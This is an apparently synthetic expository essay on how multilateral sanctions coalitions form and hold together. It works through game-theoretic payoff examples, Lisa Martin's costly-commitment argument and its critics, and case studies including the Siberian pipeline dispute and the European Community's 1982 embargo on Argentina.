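# How international institutions hold multilateral sanctions coalitions together

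## Why sanctions partners are tempted to defect

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a state places on trade, finance or aid with another state, the target, to change its conduct. They may cover all commerce, as a full embargo does, or a single good such as grain or oil equipment. States often impose sanctions in groups. Usually one government, the leading sender, starts the campaign, frames the demand and asks other states to join. The states that join are its partners. International organisations, including the United Nations and the European Community, have backed some of these campaigns and stayed out of others, and political scientists disagree about how much the backing matters. The disagreement starts from the fact that partners lose trade while they take part and can usually get it back by stopping.

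A leading sender needs partners because its own embargo often does little more than redirect trade. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, defines economic coercion as disrupting exchange with the target, or threatening to, unless it meets a stated political demand. The threat has force only if the target cannot easily buy and sell elsewhere. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, draws on trade theory to explain that, for uniform goods with close substitutes, only a sender with more than half of the productive capacity can move the target's terms of trade (the prices it gets for exports relative to those it pays for imports). Few countries have that much of the capacity for any good, and none keeps it for long.

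In his figures for 110 sanctions episodes, the leading sender accounted on average for only 17.7 per cent of the target's trade, compared with 56.2 per cent for all senders together in the ten episodes with significant cooperation. In 61 of the 110, the leading sender got no cooperation. More recent simulations in Economic Policy's *The value of coalitions* suggest that if China joined the existing coalitions, Iran's losses from sanctions would rise by nearly 75 per cent and Russia's by about 22 per cent.

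### Staying out, smuggling and backing out

A state that never joins a sanctions campaign can undercut it without breaking any promise. Early's *Busted Sanctions* describes how Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did this in 2012, after the European Union had cut Iran off from SWIFT, the messaging network that most banks use for international payments. Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for lira, kept the money in Turkish banks and used it to buy gold, which international sanctions did not then forbid. After direct shipments to Iran drew bad publicity, couriers began carrying the gold to Dubai, many in their hand luggage. Turkish gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Turkey is a NATO ally of the United States, and the Emirates have been a close military ally since 1994. Early's theory predicts that close allies will be among the states best placed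 to profit from American sanctions.

Sanctions busting is trade or aid that replaces what sanctions cut off, whether it comes from firms or outside governments. Early distinguishes commercial sanctions busting from a rarer political kind, in which a government supports the target at a loss, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Only the commercial kind involves a partner's temptation to make money.

Firms inside the coalition can also trade covertly while their governments support the sanctions. The UN Security Council imposed a general trade embargo on Yugoslavia in May 1992 and conceded six months later that it was not working. It then added customs inspectors in Macedonia, a maritime exclusion zone and a freeze on Serbian financial assets. Even so, according to a press report that Drezner cites, more than a thousand loaded trucks crossed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. In such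 cases the state has complied, at least formally, and the difficulty is policing thousands of private traders.

A partner government backslides when it openly retreats from sanctions it had agreed to apply. When President Carter embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, Argentina and the other large exporters pledged to limit their sales and not to exploit the American embargo. A few days later, the Soviet government offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price. Argentina dropped out, and in April it signed a five-year supply agreement.

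Drezner explains that the pressure to backslide tends to grow over time. Exporters who depend on the target's market complain first. After a while they can also argue that the sanctions have not changed the target's behaviour, and other groups that dislike trade restrictions join them. Smuggling adds to the pressure because it enriches people outside the state's control, which gives a government a reason to legalise what it cannot stop. Inspectors make smuggling harder, but they cannot stop a minister from announcing a change of policy. A threat to punish a departing partner is not very credible either, because the coalition's reasons for carrying it out seem much weaker once the partner has left.

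### Two suppliers and one market

In *Reputation or interaction?*, Walentek (2022) derives the temptation to defect from competition for the target's market. Two states sell the target the same good, such as computer processors, and have the same unit cost. Each state decides how much to ship, and the total determines the price. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Some numbers make the mechanism visible. Let the price fall by one for every unit shipped, and let demand minus unit cost (the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of a unit) be 12. If the two states ship q₁ and q₂, the first state's profit is

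q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

The first state's best shipment is (12 − q₂)/2, and by symmetry the second's is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each ships 4. The margin over cost is then 4, and each state earns 16. A state that imposes an embargo earns nothing from this trade. If only one does so, the other has the market to itself, ships 6 at a margin of 6, and earns 36.

The target still imports 6 units, down from 8, at a higher price. This hurts it somewhat because the remaining supplier has market power. If there had been ten suppliers to begin with, losing one would have cut total shipments only from about 10.9 to 10.8.

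If only profits count, each state prefers to trade whatever the other does, and both do better when both trade (16 each) than when both sanction (nothing). The states face a dilemma only if joint sanctions achieve something they both want. Walentek adds this shared benefit in a second, simplified game, where each state gains b from the other's cooperation and bears a cost c for its own. The two games can be combined in one table by assuming, for illustration, that each state gets a political benefit of 30 when both sanction and 4 when only one does. Both states get this benefit regardless of who sanctions, because even a state that keeps trading with an aggressor gains if the aggressor retreats.

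| This state | The other state | Profit from trade | Political benefit | Payoff to this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Sanctions | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Trades | Sanctions | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Trades | Trades | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Sanctions | Trades | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose two states each choose whether to sanction a target or trade with it. If one sanctions, the other gets a payoff of 40 by trading and 30 by sanctioning. If one trades, the other gets 16 by trading and 4 by sanctioning. Each state does better by trading whatever the other does, so both trade, and each gets 16 instead of the 30 it would have received if both had sanctioned. Situations like this, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off, are called prisoner's dilemmas.

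With the solitary benefit fixed at 4, the dilemma exists as long as the joint benefit is between 16 and 40. Below 16, joint sanctions are not worthwhile. Above 40, a state does better to sanction if it is confident that the other will, so the problem becomes trust. Some real coalitions may be like this, and reassurance would help them more than punishment.

### What changes the sums

The dilemma also depends on the political benefit being shared. Suppose a government receives an additional benefit only if it takes part. In the table, an extra 10 makes it indifferent between sanctioning and trading while its partner sanctions, and anything above 12 makes sanctioning the better choice even if the partner trades. Leading senders can create this incentive in several ways. A side payment is money or another benefit given to a partner in return for cooperation. Issue linkage ties cooperation on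 sanctions to something the partner wants or fears on another matter. Secondary sanctions make defection less attractive by penalising third-country firms or states that deal with the target. The United States used them in the Turkish gold affair against those who traded precious metals with Iran.

Governments may also have a domestic incentive to take part in sanctions. Walentek (2019), in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, compares the collective-action account with a symbolic one, in which leaders join because voters like to see their government act with others, whether or not the target gives way. Only governments that take part win this approval, so if it were strong enough, they would not be tempted to defect. However, Walentek's statistical tests favoured the collective-action account.

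Leading senders also differ from their partners in how much they value sanctions. If the leading sender gets 60 from joint sanctions and 20 from sanctions by one state alone, and the partner's values are unchanged, the leading sender will impose sanctions whatever the partner does, and the partner will keep trading and collect 40. If the partner joined, it would lose 10 and the leading sender would gain 40, so a side payment between 10 and 40 would leave both better off. Actual burdens are also uneven. In the simulations in Economic Policy, costs fall disproportionately on small states close to the target. To spread the losses evenly, members would have to pay one another $2.9 billion in the Iranian case and $4.9 billion in the Russian one, and the United States would pay the most.

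The target can bid too, as the Soviet Union did for Argentine grain. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a third state that both the sender and the target court. To win, the sender must at least match the most the target could offer without ending up worse off than it would be under sanctions. As a result, the sender can't inflict some levels of harm that it otherwise could. In the model, the sender sometimes does best by making a high offer and losing, because the target then has to pay the bystander so much that the payment itself inflicts the harm the sanctions were meant to cause.

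When a leading sender polices its own firms more strictly, it makes defection more profitable for its partners. Walentek observes that the profit of a state that keeps trading then moves towards the monopoly level. In the numerical example, suppose the sanctioning state's firms can still reach the target through third countries at an extra cost of 3 a unit. They ship 2 units, and the trading state earns 25. If the extra cost rises to 6, they stop shipping and the trading state earns the full 36. Early's account of Dubai fits this pattern, since American efforts to tighten the Iran sanctions during the 1990s seemed mainly to raise Emirati profits. This is not a reason for a leading sender to enforce laxly, because leaks reduce the pressure on the target. But the usual case for enforcement omits this effect, which arises when a sender tightens at home without bringing in the other suppliers.

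The target may also retaliate, adding to the losses from reduced trade. If countersanctions lower each sanctioning state's payoff by 5, the extra reward needed to make sanctioning the better choice in every case rises from 12 to 17. Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* estimates that coalitions materially weaker than their targets impose around a fifth of all sanctions. It argues that these coalitions face a higher risk of countersanctions, which support from an international organisation can partly offset.

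### Institutional backing and three separate questions

Institutional backing means a decision by an international organisation to mandate or officially endorse sanctions. Drezner codes his cases using a similar definition, and only 24 of them qualify. A group of states that applies sanctions together without such a decision is an ad hoc coalition. The definition is broad enough to include both a binding Security Council resolution and a regional body's expression of approval. Drezner's coding does not record whether the organisation inspects cargoes, compensates states that lose from the sanctions, or has to vote again the next year.

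The claim that institutions help sanctions can mean that they bring partners in, keep partners in, or make the target concede, and each meaning requires different evidence. To show that an institution's backing brings partners in, researchers have to compare who joins with and without it, and rule out that institutions mostly endorse campaigns that were already popular. They need a record of who left and when to show that backing keeps partners in. Concessions also depend on the target's own calculations, so a coalition may recruit and keep every partner without winning any.

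A larger sanctions coalition does not always win a larger concession. Iraq is the standard example. The UN sanctions of August 1990 achieved, by Drezner's account, the widest cooperation in modern history and cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, yet Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. In 1991 and 1992 the United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building in the occupied territories, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements. Two cases are too few to show how coalition size generally affects concessions.

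Much of the statistical literature measures one aspect of sanctions cooperation and draws conclusions about another. Walentek's test measures whether a sanction had more than one sender, which concerns recruitment. Drezner measures cooperation by what states committed to at the outset, and his main regressions explain the target's concessions. In those regressions, he infers whether partners stayed or left from how the target behaved.

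## How a leading sender's costly commitment wins partners

The best-known account of how a leading sender overcomes its partners' temptation to keep trading comes from the political scientist Lisa Martin. She tested it in *Coercive cooperation* (Martin 1992) on 99 sanctions campaigns since 1945 and on four detailed cases, and gave a shorter version in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993). In her argument, the leading sender counters free riding with issue linkage, threatening partners that stay out or offering side payments to those that join. This works only if partners believe that the sender will carry out the threat or make the payment. They have reason to believe it when the sender would lose a lot by going back on its word. According to Martin, high-cost sanctions and the use of international institutions both increase that loss.

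### Coincidence, coadjustment and coercion

Martin distinguishes three ways states can come to impose sanctions together, and issue linkage matters most in the third. Each corresponds to a different set of payoffs in the example of two suppliers competing for the target's market.

In a case of coincidence, each state wants to impose sanctions whatever the other does. In the example, this happens once each government gets a private benefit of more than 12 from taking part. Shared ideology may produce such a benefit, as it sometimes did during the Cold War. No state has to persuade another to join, so the leading sender's credibility hardly matters.

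In coadjustment, two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If they expect to deal with each other again, each can hold the other to the sanctions by threatening to resume its own trade with the target. Martin expects institutions to help states reach and keep such a bargain.

Coercion arises when the states want different things, as in the earlier example, where the leading sender values sanctions enough to impose them whatever its partner does. Such a sender can't credibly threaten to drop its own sanctions, because the partner knows it would keep them. It has to offer or threaten to withhold something else, such as aid, technology or access to its market. Martin (1992) argues that multilateral sanctions often come about this way, with one state using persuasion, threats and promises on the others. A large coalition is therefore weak evidence that its members agree about the target.

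### The threat game

The 1993 article models coercion as a game in which the leading sender has threatened a partner, the partner decides whether to impose sanctions, and the leading sender then decides whether to carry out the threat. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the partner would lose 15 from the threatened penalty, and the leading sender would lose 8 from inflicting it, through lost sales and damaged relations. The payoffs then depend on whether the leading sender loses anything by backing down.

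| Outcome | Partner | Leading sender, no price for backing down | Leading sender, price of 12 for backing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner joins | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Partner stays out, leading sender punishes | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| Partner stays out, leading sender backs down | 40 | 20 | 8 |

The leading sender decides last, so solving the game starts with its choice. If backing down carries no penalty, the leading sender gets 20 by backing down and 12 by punishing, so it backs down. The partner foresees this and keeps trading, which gives it 40. If backing down carries a penalty of 12, the leading sender gets only 8 by backing down and still gets 12 by punishing, so it would punish. The partner then gets 30 by joining and 25 by staying out, so it joins.

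The penalty must exceed the 10 that the partner gives up by joining, and the leading sender must also lose more by backing down than by punishing. Without that commitment, a harsher penalty doesn't help, because the partner never expects to suffer it. It may even make the threat less credible if the sender also loses more by inflicting it.

Martin notes that side payments work in much the same way. The leading sender promises a payment if the partner joins, and must then decide whether to pay. If it would lose 12 by breaking its word, it would honour a promise of 11 but not one of 15. The partner needs more than 10, so only offers between 10 and 12 are both attractive and believable. The leading sender also has to pay when a promise succeeds, whereas a successful threat costs it nothing.

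When both sides know all the payoffs, nobody carries out a threat. The partner joins if it believes the threat, and the leading sender gains nothing by threatening if it expects the partner not to believe it. Martin points out that this would change if the partner were unsure of the leading sender's resolve. Suppose the partner thinks there is an even chance of punishment. Staying out is then worth 32.5 on average, more than the 30 it would get by joining, so it stays out. A resolute leading sender then punishes a partner that would have joined had it known of that resolve.

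### Audience costs

In political science, an audience cost is the political loss a government suffers, at home or abroad, for breaking a public commitment. Martin credits the idea to James Fearon's 1990 conference paper on deterrence. A government that mobilises troops and then retreats looks worse than one that never mobilised, so mobilising is stronger evidence of its resolve than a private warning. Martin applies the same reasoning to a government's dealings with its allies.

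Costly sanctions could create audience costs in several ways. Exporters who lost markets to a sanctions campaign may resent a government that abandons it. Allies that followed at some expense may refuse to follow again. When the leading sender works through an institution, the other members also see its commitment, and they may have other business with it. Martin's cases include Britain's sanctions campaign against Argentina during the 1982 Falklands War, in which Britain worked through the European Community.

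Announcements alone may be enough when states' interests are closer than in the coercion case, and Martin accepts that such "cheap talk" may then have significant effects. If the only obstacle is trust, a statement of intent could remove it.

Losses may also make it easier for a leading sender to retreat, because the people who bear them may want the sanctions to end. The effect of the losses then depends on whether these people have more influence than those who would object to a retreat.

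### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982, Western European governments resisted American sanctions that affected a Soviet pipeline for carrying Siberian gas to Western Europe. Their companies had contracted to supply pipe, compressors and turbines for it. In December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms making equipment under American licences. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy refused to comply and wanted their companies to honour the contracts. The European Community protested formally in August.

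The United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while it asked European engineering firms to give up their Soviet customers. Reagan had lifted Carter's grain embargo in April 1981, and in July 1982 he offered Moscow a one-year extension of the grain agreement. Administration officials defended the sales by arguing that the Soviet Union spent hard currency on grain but would earn it from gas. The distinction makes some economic sense, but it did little for American credibility. If the administration was unwilling to upset American farmers over Poland, it was unlikely to accept the much larger losses of a trade war with Europe.

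Some American manufacturers lost orders because of the embargo. Martin records that firms lobbied their representatives heavily to loosen the sanctions and members of Congress introduced bills to end the unilateral measures. She infers that Congress would not have supported escalation into a trade war. The losses had created a domestic audience that would reward the president for retreating.

In late August the administration nevertheless began to carry out its threats. It denied American oil and gas technology to several European suppliers, including the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser. European governments did not give way. In November Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions and announced that the allies had agreed to work towards a common policy on East–West trade, though France denied being party to any such agreement.

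This sequence can't happen in the threat game with full information. Uncertainty about American resolve could explain why the Europeans held out until August, but it seems to explain their later conduct less well, since the penalties were by then in force. They may have doubted that Washington would go further, as Martin's reading of Congress implies. Or they may have believed every threat and decided that the contracts, the gas and their objection to American law applying on their territory mattered more than the penalties. A costlier American commitment, such as a grain embargo, might have helped in the first case, but in the second it would have made little difference without larger penalties.

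Carter's grain embargo only partly fits the theory. It imposed a visible cost on American farmers and won early pledges of restraint, as Martin would expect, but Argentina soon dropped out. A leading sender's sacrifice may help recruit partners without keeping them in the coalition.

### The test on 99 campaigns

Martin looked for evidence beyond individual disputes in the sanctions cases compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, whose descriptive study of sanctions was then the most comprehensive. Critics had disputed how the study scored success, but Martin didn't use that score because she wanted to explain cooperation among the senders rather than the target's response.

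She measures cooperation both on a four-level scale, from no cooperation to significant cooperation, and by the number of countries taking part. Her main explanatory variables are the cost of the sanctions to the leading sender, also measured on a four-level scale, and the involvement of an international institution. Cutting off aid can rank at the bottom of the cost scale because it saves the leading sender money.

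A method called ordered probit suits the four-level scale because the step from "none" to "minor" may not be as large as the step from "modest" to "significant". The method assumes that each case has an unobserved cooperation score, a weighted sum of the explanatory variables plus a random term. Cut points divide the scores into the four levels, and the method estimates the weights and cut points together.

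For example, if the cut points are 0, 1 and 2 and the random term follows a standard normal distribution, a case with an expected score of 0.5 has about a 7 per cent chance of reaching the top level of cooperation. If costlier sanctions raise the expected score to 1.5, that chance rises to 31 per cent, and the chance of no cooperation falls from 31 to 7 per cent. The effect of a given weight on these chances depends on the case's initial expected score.

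Martin uses a negative binomial model for the count of countries. The Poisson, the simplest model for counts, assumes that the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean, which suits events that happen independently. But states watch one another before joining a coalition, and one state's decision may lead others to join, an effect called positive contagion. The negative binomial model allows the variance to exceed the mean, and Martin's estimates point to positive contagion.

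Martin reports that costly measures coincide with high levels of international cooperation. She concludes that the involvement of institutions and the leading sender's willingness to bear heavy costs are the central influences on credibility. The predictions for individual campaigns are much less certain. For every combination of cost and institutional involvement in her table of expected numbers, the 95 per cent interval is wide enough to include a single country. Martin therefore warns against reading the expected numbers as precise estimates and puts more weight on the estimated coefficients. This is reasonable, since a model can detect an average difference between groups of cases without predicting individual cases accurately. But a government planning a campaign could not use these results to work out how many partners a given sacrifice would attract.

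Anyone checking the results with Zelig's *sanction* (2021), a public version of the data distributed with a statistical software package, will have 78 cases rather than 99. According to its documentation, this version contains errors that have since been corrected, and users should contact Martin before publishing from it.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Martin states that her cost variable indicates the strategy the leading sender chose, not the audience costs it created. She assumes that a costlier strategy makes reneging more politically damaging. The test therefore relates the cost of sanctions to partners' cooperation without observing the commitment that is supposed to connect them. An expensive export ban imposed quietly might create less public commitment than a cheap measure that a president announces on television.

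Costly sanctions may also be more common in disputes that partners already care about. Governments are more likely to accept heavy losses after an invasion than over a minor expropriation, and other governments are more likely to care about the invasion too. If each partner gets enough private benefit from joining, the coalition forms without the leading sender's sacrifice persuading anyone, but the data would still show costly sanctions alongside wide cooperation.

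The signs of contagion could appear even if every state decided alone. Counts vary more than a Poisson model allows when states imitate one another, but also when cases differ in some way the researcher hasn't measured. If a few disputes alarm everyone and most alarm almost nobody, there will be a few large coalitions and many small ones.

Causation could also run the other way. A leading sender may choose costly sanctions because it already expects other countries to join. Its exporters will object less to an embargo if their foreign competitors have to stop selling too. To separate this from Martin's explanation, researchers would need to know what each government expected when the leading sender chose its measures. Her case studies may contain such evidence because they trace the order of events, which a table of completed campaigns omits.

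Martin observes that one state usually takes the lead in sanctions, but acknowledges that this may be partly an artefact of studying only sanctions that were imposed. Cases in which every government waited for another to start never entered the data. Leading senders may also have dropped plans when they found that no partner would follow. If these were mostly plans for costly sanctions, the costly cases that remain in the data would show more cooperation than costly commitments normally bring.

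Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, addresses the same problem in research on whether sanctions succeed. He estimates the decision to impose sanctions and their success together, and finds that the two are linked. His study doesn't test who joins a coalition, so it can't show how far off Martin's estimates are. But his finding is a reason to doubt that actual sanctions are a fair sample of the disputes in which states might have used them.

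### Mansfield's objections and Martin's later view

Even if institutions make commitments more credible, the effect may vary from case to case. Mansfield (1995), in *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions*, reviews Martin's book and one by Michael Mastanduno on Western export controls. He accepts that institutions can do much to promote cooperation, but argues that their effect is likely to depend on members' domestic politics, the type of institution, the strategy it serves and the distribution of power among members.

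Industries that lose from sanctions may push a government to abandon an international commitment, but the government may also use the commitment to convince them that its hands are tied. Membership does not guarantee effort. Mansfield notes that dissatisfied members of CoCom, the Western committee on strategic exports, could relax their enforcement without leaving the committee. A variable that records only whether an institution was involved would not capture these differences.

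Mansfield also disputes Martin's claim that her results contradict hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international cooperation depends on a dominant state. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had found that sanctions that did more economic damage tended to attract less cooperation, and that American sanctions succeeded far more often before 1973 than after. Many analysts date the end of American dominance to about that time. Mansfield argues that these findings and Martin's results together suggest that dominant states get less cooperation but more success than smaller leading senders. Who is right depends partly on whether the theory is about attracting partners or about forcing concessions from the target.

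He also worries that a member state or an interest group may capture the institution and use it for its own purposes. For example, an industry might support an embargo because it shuts out a competitor. Partners that suspected such capture would have less reason to treat the institution's endorsement as a sign of the leading sender's commitment.

By 2017 Martin herself had come to see institutions as weak commitment devices that can still serve as useful costly signals. A commitment device changes what a government will want to do later by making it more damaging to back down. A costly signal reveals what a government already wanted, because one without much resolve would be unwilling to take the same action.

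Suppose that a leading sender must accept delay and concessions equivalent to a loss of 15 to win an institution's approval. A government that expects to gain 40 from its partner's cooperation will accept this loss, and one that expects to gain only 10 will not. The partner can therefore tell how much the government values its cooperation, even though a loss already incurred does nothing to deter a later retreat. Whether approval works as a signal or by creating audience costs, institutional involvement should go with wider cooperation, so the correlation in the 99 campaigns can't show which explanation is right. A change of government might, because audience costs could still restrain a new president if voters and allies held the office to its earlier promise, whereas a signal reveals only the resolve of the government that sent it.

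## What an institution adds to a promise

A partner that joins a sanctions campaign makes its own promise. In the opening example of two suppliers, a state that keeps its promise gives up 10 if the other state keeps its promise too (getting 30 instead of 40) and 12 if the other does not (getting 4 instead of 16).

An international organisation can change what a coalition partner gets, knows or expects. Drezner argues that organisations channel side payments, spread information about who complies, reassure members that others will keep to the sanctions, and help governments resist pressure from domestic lobbies. Martin adds that governments can link sanctions to other issues decided in the same organisation.

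### Linking issues inside one body

Members of an organisation also deal with one another there on matters such as budgets, subsidies and appointments. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argue that members can therefore exchange favours and retaliate against a cheater on another matter. Drezner makes a similar point about reputation. A state that quits an ad hoc coalition harms only that campaign, but one that breaks an organisation's mandate also weakens a body from which it wants other things.

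In the example, a reputational cost above 10 stops a state from trading if its partner sanctions, and a cost above 12 stops it even if its partner trades. Between 10 and 12, the state's choice depends on what it expects its partner to do. With a cost of 11, trading is worth 29 if the partner sanctions and 5 if it doesn't, so the state does better to sanction if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do the same.

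Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without any separate penalty. Suppose the two states face the same choice round after round, and each sanctions until the other trades, then trades for good. A defector gains 10 once and afterwards gets 16 a round instead of 30, a loss of 14. If δ is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to this one, it keeps its word when

10 ≤ 14δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 10/24, about 0.42.

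A government gives future rounds less weight if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next one. Walentek derives the same kind of condition from a simpler game, in which cooperation requires the chance of meeting again to be at least the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. The condition for reputation in that game replaces the chance of meeting again with the chance that a state knows how the other has treated third parties.

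Repetition works this way only if the leading sender would resume trade itself. In Martin's coercion case, the leading sender would not, so it still needs a penalty or a reward on some other matter.

### Compensation

A side payment has to cover the same gap of 10, or a larger gap for a state that depends heavily on the target's market. If the partner could earn 50 instead of 36 by trading alone, the gap would be 24. The payment also has to continue, because a partner that received the whole sum on joining would have the same incentive to trade with the target in the next round.

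According to Drezner, international organisations can channel payments to wavering members of a coalition. His example is the money that went to Jordan, Turkey and other states bordering Iraq that applied the UN sanctions. However, the United States also forgave large debts to obtain and enforce the sanctions, so it is hard to tell what the UN contributed beyond what a rich leading sender would have paid anyway.

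### Information

Retaliation is slower when cheating is hard to see. If a defector in the repeated game can trade for two rounds before the other state notices, it gains 10 twice, and the weight on the future must reach about 0.65 instead of 0.42 to deter cheating. An organisation that collects trade figures or inspects cargoes can shorten the delay. Drezner adds that weak states will accept an international body's inspections, which would look like a violation of sovereignty if another state carried them out.

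Better information mostly helps against smuggling and quiet exemptions, not against open backsliding.

### Reassurance

Reassurance alone cannot solve the dilemma in the example, but it could if joint sanctions were worth 45 instead of 30. If p is the chance that the other state keeps its sanctions, sanctioning would then be worth 45p + 4(1 − p) and trading would be worth 40p + 16(1 − p). Sanctioning is better when p exceeds 12/17, about 0.71.

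This level of confidence is hard to reach, especially in a larger group. If the joint benefit disappeared when any one of nine partners left, and each partner decided independently, a state would have to be about 96 per cent sure that each would stay. Regular meetings can help because each government hears the others commit and knows that they all heard the same commitments.

### Cover against lobbies

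A government may value sanctions enough to maintain them but still give in to its exporters. Suppose joint sanctions are worth 45 to it, but the exporters' anger reduces that value by 8, to 37. The government then prefers to trade, which is worth 40. If it can halve the political damage by blaming an international obligation, sanctioning is worth 41. It will then maintain the sanctions, but only if it is at least 94 per cent sure that its partner will do the same, because it bears the exporters' anger even when it sanctions alone.

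Japan wanted this kind of cover in 1993–94, when the United States sought sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme. According to Drezner, Japan was reluctant to act without UN backing, partly because Japanese political parties had potentially embarrassing financial links with an association of Korean residents. He cites Jennifer Lind's view that confronting the association would have done the government far less political damage at home than an affront to the UN. The Clinton administration sought Security Council sanctions for more than a year, then stopped when it reached a deal with North Korea, the Agreed Framework. The episode is evidence that Japan wanted a UN decision before joining, but it doesn't show that such a decision would have kept Japan in the coalition.

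### Why the Community sanctioned Argentina

The Falklands crisis of 1982 offers a fuller test. On 2 April, Argentine forces invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Britain banned Argentine imports and asked the other nine members of the European Community to do the same. According to *Argentina sanctions* in Hansard, the record of the British parliament, the ten foreign ministers agreed in principle on an import ban on 10 April, and a Community regulation then put it into force. The ban was to run for one month. A Chinese-language study, *福克蘭群島衝突期間歐洲共同體對阿根廷實施制裁之探討*, explains that members expected American mediation to produce a result by 17 May. A British minister told parliament that the ban affected about a quarter of Argentina's exports (Hansard 1982).

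Bagnall (2016), in *'An Expression of Our Solidarity with You'*, considers UN Security Council Resolution 502 paramount in winning European support. The British ambassador drafted the resolution, which called for immediate Argentine withdrawal. It did not order sanctions, but it let European governments present their embargo as support for a UN demand.

The members also had reasons of their own. Argentina had seized a member's territory, and the Chinese-language study mentions fears for other disputed places, including West Berlin and French overseas possessions. Greece saw a parallel with the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. West Germany and France wanted to show their commitment to European unity, and joining the sanctions cost West Germany little, since Argentina accounted for at most half a per cent of its overseas trade. In the example's terms, some members may have gained enough privately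 to make sanctions worthwhile whatever the others did.

John Mearsheimer, a critic of institutional theories, dismissed the case, arguing that nobody had worried much about cheating and that agreement had been easy. Keohane and Martin reply that members used the Community to reduce the fear that others would profit from Argentine trade. They also point out that, outside the Community, significant support came only from Commonwealth countries and from the United States, which waited until fighting had begun. This comparison suggests that membership mattered, but members also had closer ties to Britain than most outsiders did. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also had close ties to Britain, and they imposed measures without being members.

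### What the partners wanted in return

Britain was already quarrelling with its partners over farm prices and its contribution to the Community budget. Keohane and Martin regard the link between budget contributions and sanctions as the institution's main effect. The link gave Britain's partners something to bargain with. According to Bagnall, the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, agreed to the sanctions and then argued that Britain should show the same solidarity on farm prices. His French counterpart, Claude Cheysson, made similar demands.

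British ministers denied any bargain. Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, told parliament on 5 May that support over the Falklands was not in any way associated with the budget, according to Hansard (1982). A brief of 2 June held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1982) also stated that no member had tried to link the embargo to the Community's internal disputes.

Officials in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) gave a different account in a secret paper of 14 May, *European Political Cooperation* (1982). They saw increasing evidence that partners were informally linking the embargo to farm prices and the budget. They also wanted the embargo renewed for a full month, partly because a two-week renewal could put the next decision at an awkward stage of the budget talks. The paper is better evidence than Pym's denial, because if Pym had admitted to a bargain, he would have had to explain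 what Britain had conceded.

It is harder to show that the link between sanctions and farm prices kept any government in the embargo. On 18 May the agriculture ministers adopted the new farm prices over a British veto, setting aside the informal rule that had let a member block decisions touching its vital interests. Six days later, eight governments, including Britain's, were still maintaining the embargo. Partners that had been using the sanctions as leverage over farm prices no longer needed to after winning the vote, so they would have behaved the same way as partners that had never made the link.

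### The renewal of 17 May

The fighting weakened the coalition within the first month. After a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May, Britain called a special meeting of the members' senior diplomats in Brussels. The Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Report of Special Meeting of the Political Committee* (1982) records a British official briefing them on 4 May. Ireland publicly called for an end to the embargo the same day. Ministers met the following weekend and put off the decision on renewal until 16 May, the day before the embargo expired, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EC ministers sidestep early vote on Argentine sanctions*.

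The FCO paper surveyed the other nine governments and warned of a domino effect, in which opposition from a significant minority would lead other members to oppose renewal when they might otherwise have accepted it. Officials expected France to support renewal, and probably West Germany too if it received reassurance, though Chancellor Schmidt had reportedly said that Britain had no blank cheque. Italy faced pressure from business, the Socialist party and the large population of Italian origin in Argentina.

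Denmark supported the embargo but objected to the legal procedure. It regarded sanctions as foreign policy, which each state should carry out by national law, not part of the Community's trade policy. British officials thought the Danish government might give way once it had resisted enough to convince voters that it had been forced to. They noted that the Presidency had brought forward a meeting of senior diplomats partly to give Denmark political cover.

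Under the Community's trade rules, 45 of the members' 63 weighted votes were enough to renew the ban. Ireland and Italy had 13 votes between them and Denmark had 3, so the other seven members could have outvoted all three. But Britain was relying on the veto in the farm-price dispute, so officials advised letting others suggest a majority vote.

The foreign ministers met in Luxembourg on 17 May. The FCO's *Falklands* (1982), a telegram sent that night under Pym's name, describes three and a half hours of argument. Cheysson warned that lifting the ban would lead other countries to follow and could wreck the peace talks at the UN. Emilio Colombo of Italy said he could not endorse an extension. When the Belgian chairman proposed a vote, the Danish minister insisted that foreign-policy meetings worked by consensus. Genscher suggested turning the meeting into a formal Council, which could vote,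 but the Danish minister replied that this would require unanimity.

Gaston Thorn, president of the European Commission, proposed a compromise under which seven members extended the ban for a week and Denmark applied it while preparing its own legislation. Italy and Ireland stopped applying it but agreed to consult the Commission so that their exemption would not distort trade. The Dutch minister called the result a "monstrosity". On 24 May the ban's supporters renewed it indefinitely, again without Italy and Ireland.

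### What Italy and Ireland did

Italy and Ireland both backslid, but they did not give Argentina unrestricted access to the Community market. According to the FCO telegram, they promised to do everything possible to prevent Argentine goods from entering. An American report, summarised in records held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, gave a narrower version of the promise: the two countries might resume their own imports but would not pass the goods on to the rest of the Community. Italy also kept its arms ban and continued to condemn the invasion.

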